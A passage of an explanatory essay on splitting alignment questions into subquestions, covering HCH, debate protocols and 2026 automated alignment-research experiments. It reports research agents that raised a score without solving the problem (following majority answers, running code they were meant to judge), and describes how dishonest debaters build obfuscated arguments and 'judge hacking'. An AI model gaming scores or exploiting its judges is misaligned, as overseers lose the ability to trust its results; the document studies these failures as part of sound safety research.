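Others objected that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agrees that some problems divide well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he asks whether alignment requires solving even one subproblem that people cannot divide "without missing some crucial consideration". A method that keeps splitting problems into parts has to succeed at every one of them. This requirement seems too strict if somebody can leave an awkward subproblem whole and give it to one person for a month. But that person would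 need much of the context that the splitting was meant to make unnecessary.

### Whether HCH would share the faults of a bureaucracy

Wentworth calls HCH, Christiano's tree of copies consulting copies, an "infinite bureaucracy", and his argument depends on how closely HCH resembles a bureaucracy. Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's outcome. Before anyone had played, he wrote that a hard puzzle would take a relay at least 50 times as long as it would take him, or about 1,500 players, and would probably never be solved unless one player could solve it alone in ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, although he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four and just working out the answer. He would have been much more optimistic if each person had half an hour. Shah has more hope for HCH than Wentworth does, but both expected such experiments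 to go badly, so the result gives little reason to prefer either view.

Shah thinks their disagreement comes from several differences between HCH and a real bureaucracy:

- Employees often don't share the goals of their organisation. An AI trained to do a task might just do it, and identical copies should have fewer conflicts with each other.
- Teaching a sophisticated way of working to a large staff costs more with every person. Copies of a single model need to learn it only once.
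- If every agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can try.
- Outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can often ignore.

Wentworth accepted the point about learning a way of working once, but added that if HCH depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should already be testing it on people. The size of the tree did not persuade him, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. On goals, he asked why models that imitate people would behave any better than people do.

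The point that Wentworth accepted is also the most promising one for choosing subquestions. A company could work out a careful routine for splitting questions, and every copy would follow it. The routine might include asking several copies what a draft list leaves out. The volunteers in the relay never had time to develop such habits. Less office politics would also help by removing one motive for leaving an awkward question off the list, but the engineer who forgot to ask about reversible damage had no such motive.

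Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, asked Wentworth why the failures of human institutions should carry over to copies who share the same goals. Economists usually explain why firms exist, and why markets are inefficient, with models in which people have different interests. Most of the inefficiencies in these models disappear if everyone has the same interests. HCH also has unlimited free labour for coordination. Wei Dai is pretty sceptical about HCH for several reasons, but was asking only why shared goals and free labour together wouldn't be enough to prevent these failures.

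Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is a lack of information. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who generally wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic, where the residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that anyone could take any risk and pay the house $1 for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. From the price, everyone could see how much their choices affected the others, which good intentions alone had not shown them. Wei Dai didn't dispute this, but replied that people with conflicting interests would also distort the prices, and that laborious work matters less when labour is free.

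Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. Somebody far down ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, whether or not it is true, each person on the way up passes it on. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top will be the ones people are most likely to repeat. But sending such a message is also the only way to tell the person at the top about an omitted consideration, such as the unreliable backups the engineer knows about. Blocking all such messages would leave the omissions in place, while allowing them requires people who can tell the important ones from the merely persuasive.

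### Early tests that fixed the split in advance

The first machine-learning experiments on decomposition did not help to settle this argument, because their designers had chosen the split beforehand. This made the problem much easier, as one task from the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues shows. The model must add up the values of a function over all six-digit strings of 0s and 1s that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark can be either digit. A hand-written program supplies the subquestions by replacing the first question mark with a 0, then with a 1. It asks for both sums and adds them. Every matching string has one digit or the other in that position, so the two subquestions cover every string exactly once, and addition is certain to be the right way to combine the answers. The split therefore cannot omit anything, a guarantee that nobody can give for tests,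 probes and attacks.

OpenAI then tried a task without such guarantees. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People trained it by writing summaries and comparing the model's attempts, which they could do quickly because they never had to read the whole book. Without splitting the books, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

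Wu and colleagues describe a general method in which a model can either "decompose" a task into simpler ones or "respond" to the task once it has their results. They trained the model only to respond, since an algorithm could decompose the task by dividing up the text.

To test the system, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as some human summaries did, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than any single step, because errors accumulated from step to step.

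Splitting the text caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only part of it and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail in a mystery novel may seem trivial until the end, and that a slow build-up of love or resentment may consist of moments too small to appear in any chapter's summary. They supplied summaries of earlier chunks as context for later ones, but this didn't help with clues that the summaries had left out.

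During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. A higher-level summary could therefore get full marks even if the clue that explained the plot had been left out two levels below. Only the readers in the final test, who knew the whole book, could notice the omission. A company using a research agent has no equivalent reader who already knows everything relevant and can compare it with the three reports.

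Moving the boundaries between chunks also changed the summaries significantly, even when the model was set to give the same output every time for the same input. The algorithm placed these boundaries partly at random, without regard to what was important in the book. A person who chooses subquestions on purpose has far more influence on the result than these boundaries did.

Both experiments are outdated as measures of what AI can do, since current models can read a long novel in one go. Wu and colleagues suggested that a learned procedure for splitting the task might fix some of the problems they saw, but doubted it would fix all of them.

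### Asking how to ask

Hugh, the person in HCH, can first ask the machine "How should I break this down?" instead of thinking of the subquestions unaided. But that question only goes to another Hugh, who must either write a list of subquestions or pass the question on again.

In a discussion beneath Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), one reader asked how the process ever ends if Hugh, the person answering a question, can always consult copies of himself. Another replied that if every Hugh forwards the question unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of copies in which nobody does any work. The process does end if every Hugh passes on only easier questions. To prove a theorem, Hugh might ask for proofs of three simpler statements that together imply it, and the copies who receive these can divide them further until the proofs are short. However, "How should I break this down?"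 is not clearly easier than the original question, because finding the right intermediate statements may be most of the work of proving a difficult theorem.

If Hugh adopts whatever list the machine gives him, the definition of HCH doesn't determine what the list will be. The machine must return what Hugh would say after consulting it. If it returns the list about tests, probes and attacks, Hugh repeats that list, so the machine has imitated him perfectly. The same is true if it returns three irrelevant questions, or any other list. Christiano accepted the general point that HCH can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and said he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding" the right one.

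So at some level a Hugh has to write the list of subquestions himself. Delegation can postpone this, and it can give the job to a copy who has a whole day for it, which is better than a hurried first guess. In the ideal tree, that copy is still a person working without AI. But in any system a company could build, the assistants are trained models, so a manager who asks one how to break down her question is letting an AI choose the subquestions. Researchers have since begun to measure whether AI does this well.

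Defenders of HCH have a more ambitious version in mind. One of them argued that a sensible person at the top wouldn't split a complex question at all, because a single bad split could ruin everything below it. That person would pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community inside the tree, where many teams try different approaches and others criticise their work. Anyone unsure what the question meant could look back up the tree. A critic replied that nobody could tell from watching whether this was working, because if the community failed to ask the right questions and the person at the top didn't know what they were, its output would still look complete. The critic added that even an exact copy of the question is only an English description of what the person wanted to know, and that programmers often solve the wrong problem after a manager has explained all of it.

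The critic's argument proves less than it may seem to, as the critic partly acknowledged, because any researcher working alone also can't see the questions they haven't asked. A community with rival teams will probably catch some omissions that one person would miss, especially if its members know different things. In strict HCH, the members are all copies of one person and know the same things, which is a reason to prefer a team of different experts. The defender wanted a hand-picked team in Hugh's place.

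### Small judgments and large problems

Even with a good routine for splitting questions, each person sees very little of the problem. A reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a modest tree could solve, with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person. He guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, assuming that people could also pass along references to material without reading it, and noted that most people weren't so optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, and their combined working time would be about three million years. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

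Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this objection at length in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He picked it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. He considered people who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent this method unless they were blindly following the steps of a program that understood things they didn't.

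Not knowing a concept is a problem for the decomposer in particular, because some questions can't be asked without it. A person who knows no calculus, for example, can't ask how the slope of the error changes. They can ask what to learn next, or ask for a list of subquestions and forward them, but then somebody or something else has chosen the direction. Yudkowsky called such an arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them. He argued that good people who work in one can't make it do good, because none of them can tell what the whole is doing.

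Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people, even with little time each, to "eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". Yudkowsky replied with the example of a Go program that picks somewhat better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training new programs to imitate the longer run won't get past that point without an outside signal of whether the moves are improving, such as who won the game. Similarly, people in a tree who have only their own opinions to go by may converge on an answer that isn't good. For example, if every copy of the engineer thinks that tests, probes and attacks cover the subject, they will quickly converge on those three.

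Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do well. He was much less hopeful about people of below-average ability who live for one day, and doubted that they would ever invent the wheel. So the dispute is largely about how much time and ability each piece of thinking needs. Ought's results favour Yudkowsky when the pieces are very small. Working in ten-minute turns, 41 programmers spent nearly seven hours without correcting one line, and judges who saw a single step of an argument often didn't notice what had been left out. But an eight-hour working day is about 50 times longer than ten minutes, and the programmers had not practised working in relay, so the results don't show that the same thing would happen with day-long turns.

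Christiano had another answer to the worry about well-meaning people who can't see the whole problem. He said that a system becomes misaligned only if some process pushes it towards a harmful result, and he hoped to combine weak agents without introducing such a process. That may be a good defence against an AI that works against its users, but it doesn't help with omitted considerations, because people can fail to think of a question without anything pushing them to leave it out.

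Both men believed that experiments could settle part of their disagreement. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed, and by 2022 he had mostly done so.

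## What changes when AI proposes the subquestions

Suppose the manager asks a trained model how to break down "Is the next model safe to use as a research agent?" It gives her eight subquestions, including the team's own three, and a rule that the agent is safe to use if all eight answers are reassuring. She no longer has to write the list, but she must decide whether to rely on it. Many plans for automated alignment research assume that people can evaluate work more easily than they can produce it. For a decomposition, that depends on what she is checking for.

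She can check whether the verdict follows from the answers. For example, if the model had proposed approving the agent whenever most answers were good, she would notice that an agent could fail every question about attackers and still pass. She needs only the list to do this, and checking it is usually easier than writing it.

She can also check whether the list is missing anything, but reading it more closely won't help. If the company's backups are unreliable and no subquestion mentions them, she has to know about the backups already, or find somebody who does, to notice the gap.

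Logically, the two checks overlap, because if eight good answers guaranteed that the agent was safe, nothing important could be missing. In practice, the guarantee depends on an assumption, often unstated, that the eight subquestions cover every way the agent could do serious harm. The manager can confirm at her desk that the verdict follows if the assumption is true, but whether it is true depends on the company and the agent.

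People are bad at checking a list for omissions, as the students with the pruned fault trees showed. A list written by AI could make this worse, since eight fluent subquestions look more thorough than three. But AI also makes it easy to get a second list. If the manager asks two different models and only one list includes backups, she will find the omission by comparing the lists, though she won't find anything missing from both.

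### How well models split questions

Measurements exist for factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The subquestions are which countries were founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, had the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write splits for questions of this kind. They checked 120 of the splits by hand, 20 from each of six collections, and counted a split as valid if it was consistent with the original question and kept the intended chain of reasoning. They found that 103 (86%) were valid.

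Madhwal and colleagues also had another model compare the splits with reference versions. On average, the splits covered about 87% of the reference steps, and about 84% of the steps in the splits matched a reference step. The missing 13% is a rough measure of omissions, though they warn that automatic matching may miss valid paraphrases. They could measure omissions only because they had a complete list of steps to compare with.

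A model drafted each reference and people then verified every draft, a division of labour much like the manager's. People could verify the drafts because the steps are clear from the wording of this kind of question. Anyone who reads the question about capitals can tell that the three subquestions cover it, without knowing any of the capitals. The researchers had also removed ambiguous questions and those whose answers might change over time.

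The wording of the question about the research agent, by contrast, includes nothing about backups, employees or how long the agent will work alone. Nobody has a reference list of subquestions for it, and two competent people might write lists with little in common. A model has to know what can go wrong inside a company to split this question, whereas the question about capitals requires close reading. The 86% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would write a good list for the manager.

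Even the question about capitals is ambiguous, because "founding members" can mean two different groups. The answer today is Germany if they are the six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, but Denmark if they are the twelve that belonged to the European Union when it was formally established in 1993. The three-step split leaves this choice to whoever answers the first subquestion, and someone who only compared the split with the question would find nothing wrong.

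When a model breaks down a problem, it may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones, according to *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve a model's answers by giving it more computation. People who write a fixed list of subtasks can guard against weaknesses that models don't detect in themselves, for example by adding a step that makes the model check its own answer. But a fixed list can't adapt to the case at hand. In many systems, therefore, people write the outline and a model fills in the details.

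For the safety team, this would mean that people control the outline, keeping tests, probes and attacks as headings, while a model chooses the twenty tests under the first. However, a question about backups doesn't belong under any of the three headings, so a model that only filled in details would have nowhere to put it.

### Better reasoning or better answers

Early work on AI-written subquestions was partly about honesty. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a model's written reasoning to be what produces its answer. A model that explains its answer in one go may have reached it for some other reason, such as a hint in the prompt. They had the model write subquestions and answer each one in a separate context. This made the stated reasoning more faithful by several measures, including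 how much the final answer depended on it. But the method kept only part of the accuracy gain from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Since then, stronger models have largely stopped gaining accuracy when given a split. Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions, always using the verified splits so that a bad split couldn't cause a wrong answer. On one collection, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 32% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 59% when it saw all the subquestions. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, improved only from 85% to 88% on the same questions. On a harder collection, it fell from 54% to 46% when it had to answer each subquestion separately. The Gemini 2.5 models similarly had small gains in some cases and small losses in others.

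Madhwal and colleagues also used the splits to detect wrong answers. They rejected a direct answer if it disagreed with the one reached through subquestions. For GPT-5.1 on the first collection, 86% of the rejected answers were wrong, and the method caught 63% of all the wrong answers. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The method did less well elsewhere, and on one collection of easier questions it caught 32%.

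A company could try this with the root question by asking a model for a verdict twice, once directly and once through the eight subquestions. In the experiment the splits were complete, so a disagreement pointed to a wrong fact or a mistake in carrying out the steps. With an incomplete list, it could also mean that the model considered something in its direct verdict that the list leaves out, which the manager would want to know. But if the model never thinks of the backups, both verdicts will leave them out and agree. A disagreement also doesn't show which verdict to trust. In about two-thirds of the disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both answers were wrong.

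### Training a model to write subtasks

All these models learned to split questions as a by-product of general training. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose training a model specifically to split tasks, because they think people can't keep up with splitting very complex ones. This planner model receives a task too hard for people to judge and breaks it into subtasks. A second AI, of roughly human ability, solves each subtask and scores the solution. People have aligned this AI with their values and keep updating it as those values change. The planner combines the solutions, and an automatic verifier checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the verifier's score plus the scores for all the subtask solutions, so the planner should learn to write subtasks that a human-level judge can handle.

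The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. Their own example shows how this could fail. An AI agent must book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, using three harmless subtasks: ask a person for their favourite restaurants, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. If the agent books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits them all, it makes many useless reservations, even though it has done each subtask properly.

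Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner may combine the pieces and showing the judge a summary of the whole plan. They also advise against making subtasks too simple, because the difficulty then moves into the assembly, where nobody checks it. Their paper is a roadmap without experiments, and they say the hypothesis still needs testing.

The reward would cause more trouble for the research agent than it does for restaurants. No automatic verifier can check whether the agent is safe, so the planner's reward would come entirely from marks on subtasks it chose itself. The proposed algorithm adds these marks together. A planner could therefore raise its total by writing many subquestions that are easy to answer well, and the reward would give it no incentive to include an awkward one about backups.

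### Debate as a contest over the split

Debate gives a second AI a reason to look for faults in the first one's list of subclaims. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human judge to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One debater, the programmer, wrote the code and defends it. The other, the critic, objects that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer goes through the function step by step. The critic disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now decide the debate by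 looking up the version, without reading the program.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The researchers chose judges who reasoned carefully but were weak at physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

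Dishonest debaters exploited the split into subquestions by making several claims that were all true but together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to choose a claim to attack, but none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate question" to every round: given the subquestions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? An opponent can choose this question and argue that the claims, though true, don't support the conclusion.

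### One flaw among a hundred subclaims

The trick they could not stop works even if the subclaims do imply the conclusion. Suppose a debater argues that the research agent is safe by making 100 subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Her opponent has good independent reasons to think the agent is unsafe, so he knows the argument contains a flaw but can only guess where. If he picks a subclaim at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw. He would need about 300 such debates for a 95% chance of finding a flaw at least once. If each subclaim rests on another 100, with a single flaw at the bottom, his chance in one debate falls to 1 in 10,000.

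Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. A debater can build one without knowing where the flaw will end up. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true. She then makes two subclaims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together they imply F, so exactly one of them must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She can defend each subclaim the same way, using a new statement every time. After seven rounds she has 128 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

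This split would pass both of the manager's checks, because the subclaims imply the conclusion and nothing is missing. But its author has chosen subquestions that nobody can answer. The same thing can happen in amplification if a question is split into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer.

A judge can't reliably tell dishonest arguments from honest ones by their length, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees one debater say that a flaw in a complicated argument is unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere.

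As far as researchers studying debate could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

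### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to give sensible probabilities. They call the debater who splits the claim the prover, or Alice, and her opponent the estimator, or Bob.

1. Alice answers the root question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice's first reward is larger on average the more probability he gives to her answer.
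2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A rule that everyone accepted in advance turns these into a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and he loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
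5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, as many times as the debate has levels.
6. At the last level, human judgment replaces the rule in step 4.

In earlier kinds of debate, the opponent chose where to continue, but here Alice, the prover, chooses because she has to show where Bob is wrong. The stakes rise with every round, so if Alice is honest and loses points early, she can win them back when Bob contradicts himself or the human catches him.

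Suppose that Alice again makes 100 subclaims with one hidden flaw. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 1% chance of being it. This agrees with his first estimate that the agent is not safe, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then has to find a subclaim where his 99% is wrong. If she picks one and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gets

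0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She could do better only by knowing where the flaw is, and then Bob, who has similar abilities, could have used that knowledge too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits how much she can gain by lying, on average over many questions. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as she makes few subclaims per round. Their bound on his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so a real debate with 100 subclaims would have to spread them over several rounds.

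The protocol can also fail by rejecting a true claim. Bob can defeat a long argument, even a sound one, by doubting every step a little. An honest Alice is therefore sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. Suppose each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being changed from right to wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these changes alter the conclusion is never more than ρ × ε.

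For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they are chosen at random from the favourable studies, each of those has a 25% chance of being discredited, and the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all be true, discrediting any one of them overturns it, so ρ is 100.

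Safety arguments often need every part to hold. Three subquestions that must all have good answers give a ρ of only 3, but the figures multiply from level to level. If each question splits into three in this way for four levels, the product is 81, the number of claims at the bottom, so the debate saves nothing compared with checking them all. The company could make the argument more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim, but it would have to know that they are independent.

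Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting unstable arguments an error on the side of safety. That would be true for the research agent, where the company would turn down a safe model because nobody could make a robust enough case for it. But the protocol would also reject the long honest arguments about physics that troubled Barnes and Christiano, if each of those needed every step. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

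The definition of stability in the paper's first version also caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### A simpler protocol and its price

Those three and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. The probabilities for that pick come from the rule for combining the answers, so Bob needs to understand the structure of her argument but doesn't have to know which subclaim is false.

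Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of 99 published papers support an assumption in her research, when fewer than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. If she claims that exactly 50 of the 99 support her, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to such a narrow majority.

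If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate has d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean checking 99³, or almost a million. Li and colleagues prove that this holds for every question, not just on average, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which can answer questions but whose workings are hidden.

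These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call training real models this way the main empirical question their work raises, and expect that experiments may need looser rules. A July 2026 research update on reinforcement learning in debate games, which may not have used these rules, reported both more accurate proposals and "judge hacking". A debater that learns to exploit the judge could undermine any of these protocols, because they all end with someone's judgment.

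### When an opponent can expose an omission

Li and colleagues begin with an AI agent doing a quantitative social science project. Its instructions might not rule out calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then writing about the most surprising one. Suppose the agent does this, and Alice defends the paper with three subclaims: the data are real, the calculations are correct, and the method is standard. All three are true, but the finding may still be a fluke.

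Bob can expose this if he knows how many statistics the agent calculated, the rules let him bring it up, and he can explain to the judge why it matters. The meta-debate question would let him object that the three subclaims don't support the conclusion. The rules of Ought's film-review experiment did not allow this kind of objection.

The newer protocols give Bob less freedom. Suppose he knows about the company's unreliable backups and so puts the chance that the research agent is safe at 30%. In prover-estimator debate, Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims about tests, probes and attacks. All three have gone well, so Bob honestly gives each subclaim a probability of nearly 100%. Under the agreed rule, the agent then counts as safe, and Alice gains almost 0.7 while Bob loses as much. Bob's low estimate was right, but training on this result would teach him to leave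 the backups out of his estimates.

This doesn't contradict the theorems. Both proofs assume that the rule gives the right answer whenever all the subanswers are right, and Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify this. For the research agent, this amounts to assuming that the split has already passed the manager's check for omissions.

One remedy would be to require every split to include the further subclaim "Nothing else would change the verdict." Bob could give it a low probability because of the backups, and Alice would gain nothing by challenging him if he was right. The human judge would then only have to decide whether unreliable backups matter, which is much easier than thinking of them. But the protocols assume that the debaters have similar abilities, and in practice they may be copies of one model. If neither debater thinks of the backups, Bob will accept the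 extra subclaim and the judge will never hear about the problem.

Debaters can also influence a judge without leaving out anything that would change the verdict, by choosing which correct claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them (Holland, Zhu and Xue, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

Neither debater chose the root question. In the physics debates, people sometimes disagreed about what a problem meant, so the researchers appointed a "question-definer" who could explain the wording but did not see the debate. For the research agent, that person would have to decide whether "safe" covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, and how many months it must last. If the manager asks only whether the agent will try to deceive anyone, two excellent debaters may correctly convince her that it won't, and neither would gain by mentioning that it might accidentally delete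 the company's data.

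## Who chose the questions in automated alignment experiments

In 2026, researchers reported several experiments in which AI agents carried out alignment research for days at a time. These agents made far more choices than a debater does, but people had usually given them a problem and a score to improve. How much of the decomposer's job they took over depended on what people had fixed beforehand.

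### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak language model teaches a stronger one, and the aim is to make the stronger model much better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

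People fixed the problem, both models, the data and the measure of success, which was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, and the stronger model would get 80% right if it had learned from the correct answers. A method that brings the stronger model to 65%, using only the teacher's answers, has recovered a quarter of the gap:

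(65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25.

The agents decided how to raise that number. They proposed ideas, chose which experiment to run next, wrote the code, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

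The comparison favored the agents more than these figures suggest. The researchers were adjusting published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to be scored on the test data, which made a high final score easier to reach. Still, the agents chose well, and some of their successes came in directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

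The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the stronger model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents ran the code that the models were supposed to judge. The researchers, who had predicted none of these tricks, disqualified the results and used chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. So people still had to notice when the score no longer measured what they wanted to know.

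### Vague directions and detailed instructions

In the main experiment, each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine agents worked on the same problem without suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic reports that this team still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did, but it improved more slowly than the directed team and ended with a lower score.

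Whoever wrote the nine suggestions did part of a decomposer's work by dividing "How can we raise this score?" into nine areas to search. A gap in that list is much less dangerous than a gap in the safety team's list of tests, probes and attacks. The rule for recombination was to take the method with the best score, so a missing direction could make the team miss a good method but couldn't make a bad one look good. The agents could also explore areas nobody had suggested.

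More detailed guidance made the results worse. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues gave agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick check, train the model in full, analyse the results and repeat. An agent whose idea depended on an untested guess then had to go straight from planning to full training. Agents without a workflow tended to test the guess first with a small experiment. They had time to do this, unlike the players in Ought's ten-minute relay.

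The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the work started, and this did much worse than vague directions. The pool was heavily concentrated on a few approaches, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents committed to them kept using computing time that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. These findings come from development logs and nobody confirmed them at full scale, but they suggest that it helps to let an AI-written list of questions change as answers come in. The manager who asks a model for eight subquestions about her research agent and sends them all out at once can't use the early answers to revise the later questions.

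The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths data and 47% on programming data. Another promising method recovered 75% on maths but worsened performance on programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the range of chance.

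The researchers suspect that they got too little information out of the larger model because they only asked it to choose between two answers with a single word. They tried only one idea, so its failure is weak evidence about the others. But the agents were asked to improve a score for two small models on particular data, and they found methods that exploited features of those models and data. The score did not measure whether a method would help a commercial model.

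### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested more directly whether agents need people's ideas. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs).

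People chose the failures, the models and three to five benchmarks for each failure, and kept another hidden from the agents. They also ruled out methods that damaged a model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model. Within these limits, teams of five agents could choose any training method and build their own data. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one processor, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark.

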